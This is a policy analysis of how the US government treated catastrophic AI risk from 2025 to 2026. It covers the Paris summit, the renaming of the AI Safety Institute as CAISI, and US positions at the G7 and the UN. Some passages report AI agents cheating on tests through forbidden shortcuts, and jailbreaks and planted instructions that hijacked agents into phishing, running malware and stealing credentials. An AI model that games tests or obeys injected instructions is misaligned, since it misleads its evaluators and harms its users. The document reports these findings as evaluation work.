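Vance came closest to addressing catastrophic risk when he discussed foreign authoritarian regimes, which he said had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, spying and surveillance. He said the administration would protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and would "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He also warned governments against cheap, subsidised technology from such regimes, such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. He did not name China, but its vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting yards away, according to *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a Guardian report published in the Irish Examiner.

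So Vance did accept that AI could threaten people on a large scale if the wrong people had it. He ended by making the same point with a story about holding the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution, the day before. It had made him think of weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He counted AI among the things that "could be conceived of as dangerous", but said that holding back on it would endanger the project that Lafayette and the American founders began. The comparison with a sword covers only dangers that depend on who holds the weapon, so it leaves out loss of control, which does not depend on who built the system.

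Vance immediately followed this with the speech's only concession, saying he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", only that governments had to focus. He did not say which concerns he would keep or what the administration would do about them. Still, the concession matters for anyone judging the speech from press accounts. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, for example, reported Vance as saying that pro-growth policies should take priority over safety. He implied this, but the transcript contains no such sentence.

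Speeches are weak evidence of belief, and Vance had reasons to give this one whatever he thought about catastrophic risk. He wanted to warn the EU off American companies, attract buyers for American technology and please supporters at home who disliked content moderation. But nobody forced him to mock "hand-wringing about safety", and thezvi recorded that David Sacks, who was in charge of White House AI policy, called the speech brilliant and that Krishnan also endorsed it. The speech therefore probably reflected the views of the officials who ran AI policy. A foreign listener could reasonably have concluded that those officials worried about hostile states obtaining advanced AI and gave little thought to losing control of their own systems.

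### Why the refusal to sign is weaker evidence

The United States gave no official reason for not signing, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. The Times reported that the Americans had opposed language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and pushed to remove it (carried in Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*). An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks told the Financial Times that wording about multilateralism had put the Americans off (carried in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*). CSIS heard that the Americans objected to both, and also to references to diversity and the environment.

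These accounts are consistent with each other and with the administration's other actions. Trump had attacked diversity policies in his January orders and had already withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Jeni Tennison, who runs the British non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly it was unsurprising that this administration had turned down a commitment to inclusive, equitable and sustainable AI. Transformer had predicted the problem a week in advance from the draft's vocabulary alone.

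If those were the reasons, the refusal is almost useless as a measure of concern about catastrophic risk. An administration with the same politics would have rejected the text for its references to inclusion and the United Nations whether or not it feared catastrophe. A deeply worried one could also have objected that the text ignored the dangers it feared. Some people who do fear catastrophe wanted governments to refuse for that reason. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign. Daniel Eth, quoted by thezvi, said he was proud of the two governments that had stayed out, because the statement had sidelined loss of control and weapons of mass destruction.

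According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's account for RUSI, however, The Times reported during the summit that the United States had stipulated that the text should not mention existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future), AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a commentary from the European Policy Centre in Brussels, lists the same three objections as fact but gives no source, so it may rely on the same newspaper report.

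The surviving drafts help test this. Transformer obtained one dated 30 January, ten days after Trump took office, and its paragraph on safety is identical to the one that governments signed. It doesn't mention existential risk, but it does contain the environmental language and the references to the United Nations, which also appear in the final text. So any American who got existential risk deleted must have done it before 30 January, and the demands to remove the other two failed. It seems more likely that the organisers, who regarded existential risk as science fiction, had left it out without being asked, and that the Americans refused to sign because of what remained. Officials from EU countries saw earlier drafts on 14 January, when Biden was still president, and on 21 January. Comparing those drafts with the later text would help settle the matter.

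The new US administration, which disliked the document's whole premise, had only about two weeks to renegotiate a text that dozens of governments had nearly finished. The European Commission submitted a final version on 4 February, and every EU government had approved it by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

If the reported demand was made, it would be better evidence than the refusal, because a government that asks others not to mention existential risk wants to keep the subject off the international agenda. It may think the danger is imaginary, or fear that a shared warning would later give other governments grounds to regulate American companies. The demand reportedly also covered mentions of the environment and the United Nations, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

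### The British refusal

Britain's stated reason was nearly the opposite of the reported American one. Keir Starmer's spokesman said the government agreed with much of the declaration but felt it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions" about national security. Baroness Twycross, a minister, repeated this almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords in July (Twycross (2025)). She added that the government still intended to bring forward AI legislation.

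The statement's text supports the complaint. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), in the version EU governments received on 7 February, has a footnote limiting it to civil uses of AI, as at previous summits. The footnote left room for a sentence on terrorists or criminals using AI to make weapons, but that version does not include one. British officials also had grounds to say they were not simply copying Washington's objections. Britain joined a coalition for sustainable AI at the same summit, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that week that Britain would go ahead with compulsory testing of AI models, including those of American companies.

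Many people doubted the British government's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Someone close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which seems inconsistent with a complaint that it was too vague. Tasioulas and colleagues thought that Britain was aligning itself with the United States and that it also preferred lighter regulation than the EU. Downing Street denied aligning itself with the United States. "This isn't about the US", a spokesperson told the BBC, and according to another report, the prime minister's office said it was not aware of the American reasons.

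Both motives could have influenced Britain. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British AISI, told Transformer that the draft was "platitudes", with nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. He thought signing it would not serve the new American administration's interests, and that if the Americans declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too. A British official could have sincerely agreed and still been glad to avoid a quarrel with Washington in the week that Trump announced tariffs on steel.

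The list of signatories was a poor guide to governments' positions on AI safety. Britain still had an active testing institute and said the text was too weak on security, but judging by signatures alone would put it in the same category as the US administration, which had just cancelled its own institute's trip. It would also rank both countries below every government that signed, including many that had never tested a model.

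### Who blamed Washington and who blamed the summit

The hosts and their European partners responded to Vance by defending regulation, but said little about catastrophic risk. Macron said that rules were necessary "for AI to move forward" and that people would reject a technology they did not trust. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that AI "has to be safe". Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, who spoke just before Vance, had called for collective efforts on standards that would "address risks and build trust". China's delegation, which was promoting the country's new AI safety association, said that Beijing wanted to help set global rules. Admiral Pierre Vandier of NATO gave the starkest warning about control of any official, telling the Associated Press that people would one day have to find ways to control AI "or else we will lose control of everything"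 (Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*).

Vance heard little of this because he left after his own speech, before von der Leyen gave hers. He had also walked out of Macron's dinner the previous evening. The Times attributed that exit to comments by China, but according to a French analysis in Worldcrunch, he left just before Zhang began to speak. Research on Cold War intelligence suggests that leaders judge one another largely on vivid personal impressions. If so, these exits may have mattered as much to European leaders as the US refusal to sign.

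That French analysis blamed Washington most clearly. Its author argued that the main problem was the administration's worldview, with vocabulary a minor part. The author grouped the refusal with Trump's withdrawals from other international bodies and warned Europeans to expect more of the same over their technology laws. Torchio likewise saw international agreement on AI "cracking under the pressures of Trumpian politics". Both writers worried mainly about the United States as a partner and made little argument about what American officials believed could go wrong with AI.

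People who worked on catastrophic risk were at least as angry with France. Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft a "wasted opportunity" that included no action on risk. Peter Wildeford, in remarks that thezvi collected, said that France's "ill-advised" statement had derailed the momentum of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, compared the event to a climate summit that invites the fossil fuel industry and never mentions climate change. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also called the summit a missed opportunity, and wanted the next one to focus on AI's risks, its economic effects and keeping democracies in the lead. These critics considered the American refusal secondary because they thought the document was hardly worth signing.

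Scientists were not united against the Americans in Paris. Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats towards work, human rights and sustainability, and regretted only that the leading democracies could not agree on it. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of machine learning, praised Vance's speech as the most forceful she had heard from a head of state or government about the opportunities of AI.

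Several analysts thought the US and Europe had moved in the same direction. Mark Scott, writing for the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), observed that EU leaders had also made competition their priority. Macron promised to "simplify" European rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world", and von der Leyen announced €50 billion of public money to go with €150 billion from companies. CSIS similarly judged that Vance agreed with Macron about playing down risks and rights. This weakens any contrast between a careless America and a careful Europe, at least for that week. European leaders were also badly placed to criticise Washington for neglecting catastrophic risk, which may be one reason they did not.

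Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that Vance's speech was "a 180-degree turnaround from what we saw with the Biden administration". That is accurate about how Americans talked at these summits, but it overstates the change in policy. Fifteen months earlier the Americans had joined a warning of catastrophic harm, and now the vice-president was making fun of people who worried. But Biden had not required companies to pass any safety test before releasing a model, and Vance promised to keep protecting American chips and AI from adversaries, which had also been one of Biden's main policies.

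Ó hÉigeartaigh was among the most disappointed people there, but he drew a more practical conclusion. He admitted that he and others had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. He thought talks limited to the security of the most advanced models would threaten Vance's agenda less than a broad summit did, because they would not require economy-wide regulation. American and British testers were still working together, and he wanted them to bring in other allies later. He was assuming that the administration objected to the kind of cooperation on offer in Paris but would still deal with dangers it recognised as security matters.

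## The renaming of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025

In Paris, Vance had left open which safety concerns the administration would keep. The administration gave its fullest answer on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a new list of tasks. He kept its tests for the most familiar kinds of misuse, added work on foreign models and foreign regulation, and left out loss of control.

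Many people had expected the institute to disappear. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February (Insurance Journal, 2025). Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, and concluded that this left the institute "gutted". Fortune (2025) put the coming cuts at up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff and called the institute "effectively done for". In March, according to the German Marshall Fund, NIST told its partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The June announcement could therefore have relieved foreign officials who had followed this news, though it would have looked like a demotion to any who compared CAISI with the institute of November 2024.

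### The old mission and the new list

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI six tasks. Two NIST documents from 2024 describe much of the institute's earlier work. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August, and in November NIST described a new taskforce, led by the institute, to test models for dangers to national security.

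| Subject | AISI, to January 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Dangerous capabilities | Nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks; critical infrastructure; military uses | "Demonstrable risks, such as" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
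| Guidance | Standards for safety, security and testing | Best practices for security; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Synthetic content | Guidance on fraud, impersonation and abuse images | Absent |
| Adversaries | Preventing their misuse of American AI | Testing their models for capabilities, security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence; tracking who adopts them |
| International work | Chair of the network of institutes; common approaches to safety | Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; American dominance of standards |
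| Loss of control | Absent from the taskforce's subjects | Absent |

The new emphasis on national security had a Biden-era precedent. The 2024 taskforce included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Lutnick listed the same three departments and added the White House science office and the intelligence agencies as a group.

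The international tasks changed far more. Under Biden, the institute was supposed to help governments agree on how to test AI, partly to avoid a patchwork of rules. Lutnick also wanted it to resist other governments' rules, so NIST now had to act on the complaints Vance had made in Paris. This put CAISI in an awkward position with the EU's AI Office, which belongs to the same testing network but also regulates American companies.

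"Safety" appears in the statement only as part of the old name. The statement also omits loss of control, but this is harder to interpret because the 2024 taskforce's list did not mention it either, though that list ended with "and more". Lutnick's "such as" also leaves room for other dangers. But his condition that risks be "demonstrable" favours misuse risks, because testers can already show that a model gives useful answers about pathogens, while nobody can easily show in advance that a future model will resist correction. The statement does mention "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems, where one would naturally suspect that a foreign developer put it there.

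Lutnick explained the renaming by saying that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute, however, had no power to restrict companies. In his next sentence, Lutnick promised to keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvão (2025), a technology policy fellow at Harvard, called the language "somewhat contradictory".

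### A change of priorities or a name that helped it survive

A month later Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, argued that Washington had shifted its focus from reducing long-term risk to speed and global competition. They noted that OpenAI had proposed in March to "reimagine" the institute as a single "front door" to government for AI companies. Lutnick's statement made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact", much like OpenAI's proposal. They also analysed the 10,068 public comments on the administration's planned AI strategy. They classed 41% of the submissions from large technology companies as favouring faster development, while about 94% of those from civil society stressed the public interest and responsible AI. The new mandate was closer to the companies' preferences, though the comments do not indicate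 how CAISI's staff would carry it out.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the renaming as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie quotes him in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson's organisation wanted Congress to give the centre more money and authority, so it had a reason to stress whatever the administration had kept. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* took a middle view of the announcement, reporting that testing and guidance would continue, now in support of light regulation.

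Evidence from the next fifteen months supported Carson on the testing. In September 2025 OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described continuing work under its voluntary agreement. According to NIST (2025), CAISI's research with the British institute had led both OpenAI and Anthropic to make concrete security improvements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, cites two people familiar with the centre who said it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment work at OpenAI, was still there as head of AI safety. "Gutted" was evidently too strong a word, though it is unclear how many people the institute lost in early 2025.

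CAISI staff also did some work closely related to loss of control. In late 2025 CAISI described a tool for searching the records of its past tests for cases in which AI agents had cheated. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut to a high score is acting against its designers' intentions, which is a small and harmless version of what people who worry about loss of control fear. CAISI presented the cheating as a problem of accurate measurement, so an official who searched its publications for the phrase "loss of control" could easily have missed this work.

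The budget is weaker evidence for either side than it looks. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI's $10 million appropriation for fiscal 2026 was the same as in each of the two previous years. Half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund brought the total to about $15 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration had assigned to it. Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. IFP calculated that Washington would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. But the American institute was also short of money under Biden, so its small budget in 2026 does not show that concern had fallen.

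For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress for $27 million and 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Of the increase, $11 million would pay for testing American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and security threats. Another $5 million would go to publishing evaluations and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The administration requested this even as it proposed to cut NIST as a whole by 54%, partly because one-off projects were ending, and to reduce its spending on quantum and biological research. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, appeared. They were therefore already willing to fund more testing. However, they justified the request as a way to speed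 up innovation, spread American AI and secure "marketplace dominance".

The new name may have helped the institute survive, but this is an inference, since Lutnick gave different reasons for the change. The strongest evidence comes from the institute's later defenders. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law, and in July Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the committee that it could use more resources. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, defended the centre in a letter to the White House, praising it for warning the public about weaknesses in Chinese models, which was work Lutnick had added. Without that work, a small office that Biden's officials had created to study safety would have had less to offer a Republican Congress.

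On balance, the testers seem to have kept doing much of the same work, and the larger change was in why their superiors wanted the results. Foreign governments therefore had some reason to believe that Americans could still detect a dangerous model. They had learned little about whether Lutnick worried about such models, beyond his willingness to have people look for them.

### How the other institutes responded

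The United States had begun to drop out of joint testing before Lutnick renamed the institute. American, British and Singaporean experts led the network's first exercise, in November 2024, on a model made by Meta. The results of the second exercise came out on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists every member of the ten-member network except the United States as a participant.

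The same nine took part in the third exercise, published in July 2025, which UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls the largest the network had run. Singapore led tests of whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The better of the two models behaved safely in at most about 57% of cases in any language, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that involved only conversation. Britain led separate tests on hacking, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) stresses that the AI Office was one of three members to run them. The network could evidently carry on without American testers, at least when it was working on methods and did not need early access to an unreleased American model.

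American officials continued to participate, attending the directors' meeting in Vancouver six weeks after the renaming, according to Australia's Department of Industry. The department still described the meeting's purpose as advancing "AI safety science".

That vocabulary lasted until December 2025, when CAISI hosted the members in San Diego and they confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator of the network, which the American institute had been the first to chair. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* presented the renaming as part of a trend. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gave the official reason, that the new name reflected the network's priorities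 and the pace of AI development. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, spoke of trust, and Adam Beaumont, the interim head of the British institute, spoke of rigorous testing, but neither mentioned Washington.

The allies may have changed the network's name to keep the Americans in. The timing and the host make this plausible, but Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name in February 2025, so its officials may have needed little persuading. The network's priorities changed too. In 2024 the members' first shared priority was AI safety research, but in February 2026 UK AISI wrote that the network had "re-focused" on the science of evaluation.

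The partners also continued to describe their common project differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British had presented the same meetings as a way to build public trust. The members still reached technical agreement, and by the time they met again in Seoul in July 2026, they had finished their first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) acknowledges that this guidance built on a NIST document. The United States therefore still influenced how other governments test AI after its chairmanship had ended.

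The American and British institutes also continued to work together. On 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They had tested the model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

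Partner institutes do not appear to have criticised the renaming in public. This is weak evidence of what their officials thought, because an institute that wants American data and access has good reason to be polite. The German Marshall Fund also advised Europeans to adapt, by presenting joint projects to Washington as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children's safety rather than as AI safety initiatives.

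### What the DeepSeek evaluation showed

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The centre's first large published evaluation covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* came out on 30 September. It opens with Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A reader who stopped there would reasonably conclude that the former safety institute now advertised American products.

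CAISI's staff had compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and Lutnick's "trailing far behind" fits only some of the results. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI gave scores for the same models in a December report on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the problems in Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap was much smaller, with the best American model scoring 90.2% and DeepSeek 89%.

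CAISI was more careful than Lutnick. As MeriTalk reported, it warned that its measurements had known limitations and that including a model in the report did not imply the model's superiority "over any other model on any specific task or in general". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Hartford objected that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or stolen data, although the press materials treated the models as a security threat.

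The results most relevant to catastrophic risk concerned misuse. When the staff used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The staff also tested whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent by planting instructions that divert it from its user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow these instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The staff also counted how often each model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which has no bearing on catastrophic risk.

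No one could have told from the name "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" that its staff still ran jailbreak tests. But the evaluation is poor evidence of how much Washington worried about misuse. The government would have had reason to publish the 94% figure for a freely downloadable model whether it feared AI-assisted attacks or only wanted to sell American AI. If it had worried mainly about misuse, it might also have dwelt on the 8% figure for the American models, since they were more capable.

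CAISI's findings that did not help promote American AI are more informative. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, but found it cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them to suit the result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that no publicly known attack could hijack the Chinese model, though the model answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. A foreign expert could fairly conclude from such results that CAISI's staff were still reporting what they measured, regardless of the Secretary's accompanying statements.

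The appendix to the GLM-5.2 report also shows that CAISI measured the full capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview and two other American models with some of their safeguards switched off. Members of the public could not do this, so the developers must have given CAISI special access, which means they were still cooperating with it a year after Lutnick's statement.

Such clues depend on CAISI being free to publish. In its first year it mainly released evaluations of Chinese models, whereas the old institute had issued joint reports with Britain on models before their release. In June 2026 Budd wrote to the White House, asking it to allow publication where possible, after reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Transformer also reported the order. CAISI nevertheless published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so either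 the administration had relaxed the order or the order did not apply to Chinese models.

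## American opposition to global AI governance at the G7, the United Nations and New Delhi

When Lutnick renamed the AISI in June 2025, he told its staff to resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. Over the next eight months, the administration made similar objections in its AI strategy, at the United Nations and at an AI summit in New Delhi.

These officials sometimes rejected international control of AI and sometimes dismissed the dangers that such control would address. Only the dismissals are direct evidence of low concern. A government that fears AI-designed pathogens may still refuse to let an international body supervise its companies, because it trusts its own agencies more or expects rivals to write the rules.

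### The G7 statement in Canada

Two weeks after the renaming, the G7 leaders met in Kananaskis, Alberta. In their statement on "AI for Prosperity", dated 17 June (G7, 2025), they called for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI that benefits people, mitigates negative externalities" and promotes their national security. They never used the word "safety", and "safe" appears only in the title of an earlier plan for AI in the workplace. Negative externalities are costs that fall on people outside a transaction, which would include the harm from an AI-designed pandemic. But the only specific costs the leaders linked to the phrase came from AI's demand for energy. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

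Most of the leaders' promises were about AI adoption. Canada, as host, launched a competition to speed up adoption in public services, with workshops called "Rapid Solution Labs", and the leaders agreed on a plan to help small businesses adopt the technology. In a later declaration, the G7 (2025) technology ministers reported that the workshops had taken place and that they were compiling a catalogue of open-source tools. Canada also hosted the directors of the AI safety institutes in Vancouver that July, so it had not given up on testing.

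Japan had more to lose from the change of subject because G7 leaders had started a process to promote safe and trustworthy AI at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. Politico's *G7 skirts touchy AI safety discussion* (2025) called the Canadian text a break with that past. The Hiroshima process survived, and the leaders promised to publicise an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) scheme under which companies report how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. However, they now valued the process mainly because it would reassure the customers of small firms.

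The G7 statement is poor evidence of the American position, because all seven leaders agreed to it and the text does not show which government wanted to avoid the word "safety". France and India had already reduced safety to one short paragraph in Paris. The Americans also accepted some of the kind of language they had reportedly objected to there, including a reference to a UN agreement on digital technology and a promise to encourage girls to study science, though the words "inclusive" and "climate" are missing. Their objections in Paris may therefore have been less absolute than they seemed. In Canada they did not reject international control or deny that AI posed any risk.

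### What the AI Action Plan rejected and accepted

The White House published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. The plan described a race for "global dominance" in AI and grouped its recommendations under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

In the part on diplomacy, the White House listed the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and other bodies that had proposed rules or strategies for AI. It complained that "too many of these efforts have advocated for burdensome regulations", or for vague "codes of conduct" (the White House's quotation marks) that promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Five weeks earlier, the United States had joined the other G7 governments in promising to publicise the Hiroshima code.

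The administration still supported "like-minded nations working together" and wanted American diplomats to argue for its approach inside existing international bodies. It was also willing to accept binding rules on exports. The plan recommends that allies follow American controls on sensitive technology, and that Washington use tariffs and other pressure against those that sell technology American companies are barred from selling.

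The passages on risk are very different in tone from Vance's speech in Paris. The White House wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It added that because the United States led in AI, the dangers in American models were probably a preview of what adversaries would soon have. This is significant because it acknowledges danger in American products as well as Chinese ones. CAISI was to work with developers to test frontier models for these dangers, and federal agencies were to recruit leading AI researchers to keep the tests up to date.

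The plan also deals with synthetic DNA, as Biden's order had. It would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy from suppliers that screen both sequences and customers. The White House wanted a way to enforce this rather than rely on institutions to attest to their own compliance, and said it would be essential to work with allies so that other countries adopted screening too. The proposal suggests that the administration took the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks seriously, since American laboratories and suppliers would bear the cost. But it is only a recommendation, and the actual cost depends on enforcement.

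The White House came closest to discussing loss of control of AI in a section on research. It acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain a model's output. It recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. LawAI, a legal research group, thought these measures would probably help make frontier AI more secure. The White House's stated reason for them was that the armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems when lives are at stake. It did not suggest that a model might deliberately resist correction, although the same research would help with that problem.

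A foreign official who read only the pages on diplomacy would have learned that Washington disliked rules made by others. The pages on testing were much better evidence of concern, since they showed that the administration took misuse seriously and was at least willing to study AI control.

### Both positions at the Security Council

Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, took a harder line in New York on 24 September 2025, when the UN Security Council debated AI. Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, had told the members that humans might eventually lose control of AI irreversibly, and that governments should plan for this even if it was unlikely. Kratsios said that the Americans "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to impose "centralized control and global governance" on AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

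A few sentences later, he listed social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations that endangered progress, according to the United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He had now rejected international control and dismissed existential risk in front of one of the best-known scientists working on that risk.

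The dismissal of existential risk did not cover every catastrophe, since a biological attack could kill a million people without being existential. Kratsios also said that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between states. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* concluded that the American position reflected scepticism about "existential, large-scale risks" that would justify global rules. That conclusion is right about existential risk but too broad about large-scale risk, since the White House had called for AI tests related to weapons of mass destruction two months before.

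What Kratsios meant by "centralized control" is less clear. In August the General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on governance, which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, described as ways to connect science with policy and give every country a seat at the table. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied that the UN was not taking over AI regulation, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Kratsios was exaggerating what the UN had already done, but Guterres did want to go further. He told the Council that he wanted "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and, by 2026, a binding ban on weapons that operate without human control.

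Trump had complicated the American position a day earlier. In his speech to the General Assembly, he announced an American-led campaign to make countries comply with the Biological Weapons Convention, using what he called "an AI verification system", as Fluegel (2025) recounts for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. The convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, so effective verification would be a large step in international control. Trump described AI as a tool for catching violators, not as a source of danger, but he had endorsed international enforcement against one of the catastrophes that people fear AI will make easier. Such announcements are easy to make, so its value as a signal depends on what the administration did next.

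Russia's delegate accepted the danger that Kratsios had dismissed, but he did not want the Security Council to manage it either. He warned that a race to develop AI without matching efforts on safety could, like the arms race, "pose an existential risk to humanity's future". But he doubted that AI in general was the Council's business, and complained that Western states had too many of its seats.

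### How other governments responded

Most of the governments that asked for common rules spoke before Kratsios, so they were not answering his speech, but they had had two months to read the Action Plan. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, who chaired the meeting, said that if AI brought about humanity's downfall, the cause would probably be a failure to agree on global norms. He thought countries should compete for their national interests while cooperating for everyone's benefit. He also described a "dystopian future" of terrorism and cyberattacks if AI escaped human control. Lee avoided criticising Washington, South Korea's main ally, but his account of the danger was close to the one Kratsios called ideological.

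Sierra Leone's foreign minister said that because a few countries develop most AI, the world needed a global framework to limit the harm that those countries and their companies could do to everyone else. He asked the UN to lead in building it and called for a worldwide assessment of the risks of military AI. Panama's foreign minister called an international regulatory framework urgent and said that private development of these systems could not keep escaping public scrutiny. Pakistan's defence minister warned that "attempts to monopolize strategic advantage will fail" and wanted the UN to be central to AI governance.

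These speakers were mainly worried about autonomous weapons, disinformation and dependence on foreign technology. Lee came closest to expressing a fear of losing control of AI itself. None of the four accused the United States of ignoring catastrophic risk. In their speeches, they disagreed with Washington about who should make the rules, and much less about what they thought American officials believed. The UN press office's summary of the debate, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, did report speakers' warnings that misuse of AI could pose an existential threat to humanity. The phrase "existential threat" was therefore fairly common in diplomacy, which made the American dismissal of it stand out.

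Governments also kept working on AI governance without American support. The General Assembly held the first session of its AI dialogue the day after Kratsios spoke. Axios (2025) reported that policymakers from Singapore and India and people from the Canadian and Chinese safety institutes were discussing AI safety around the UN meetings, while the United States stayed out. It concluded that the United States might not join any future global agreement on handling AI disasters, which does not imply that American officials were unconcerned about them.

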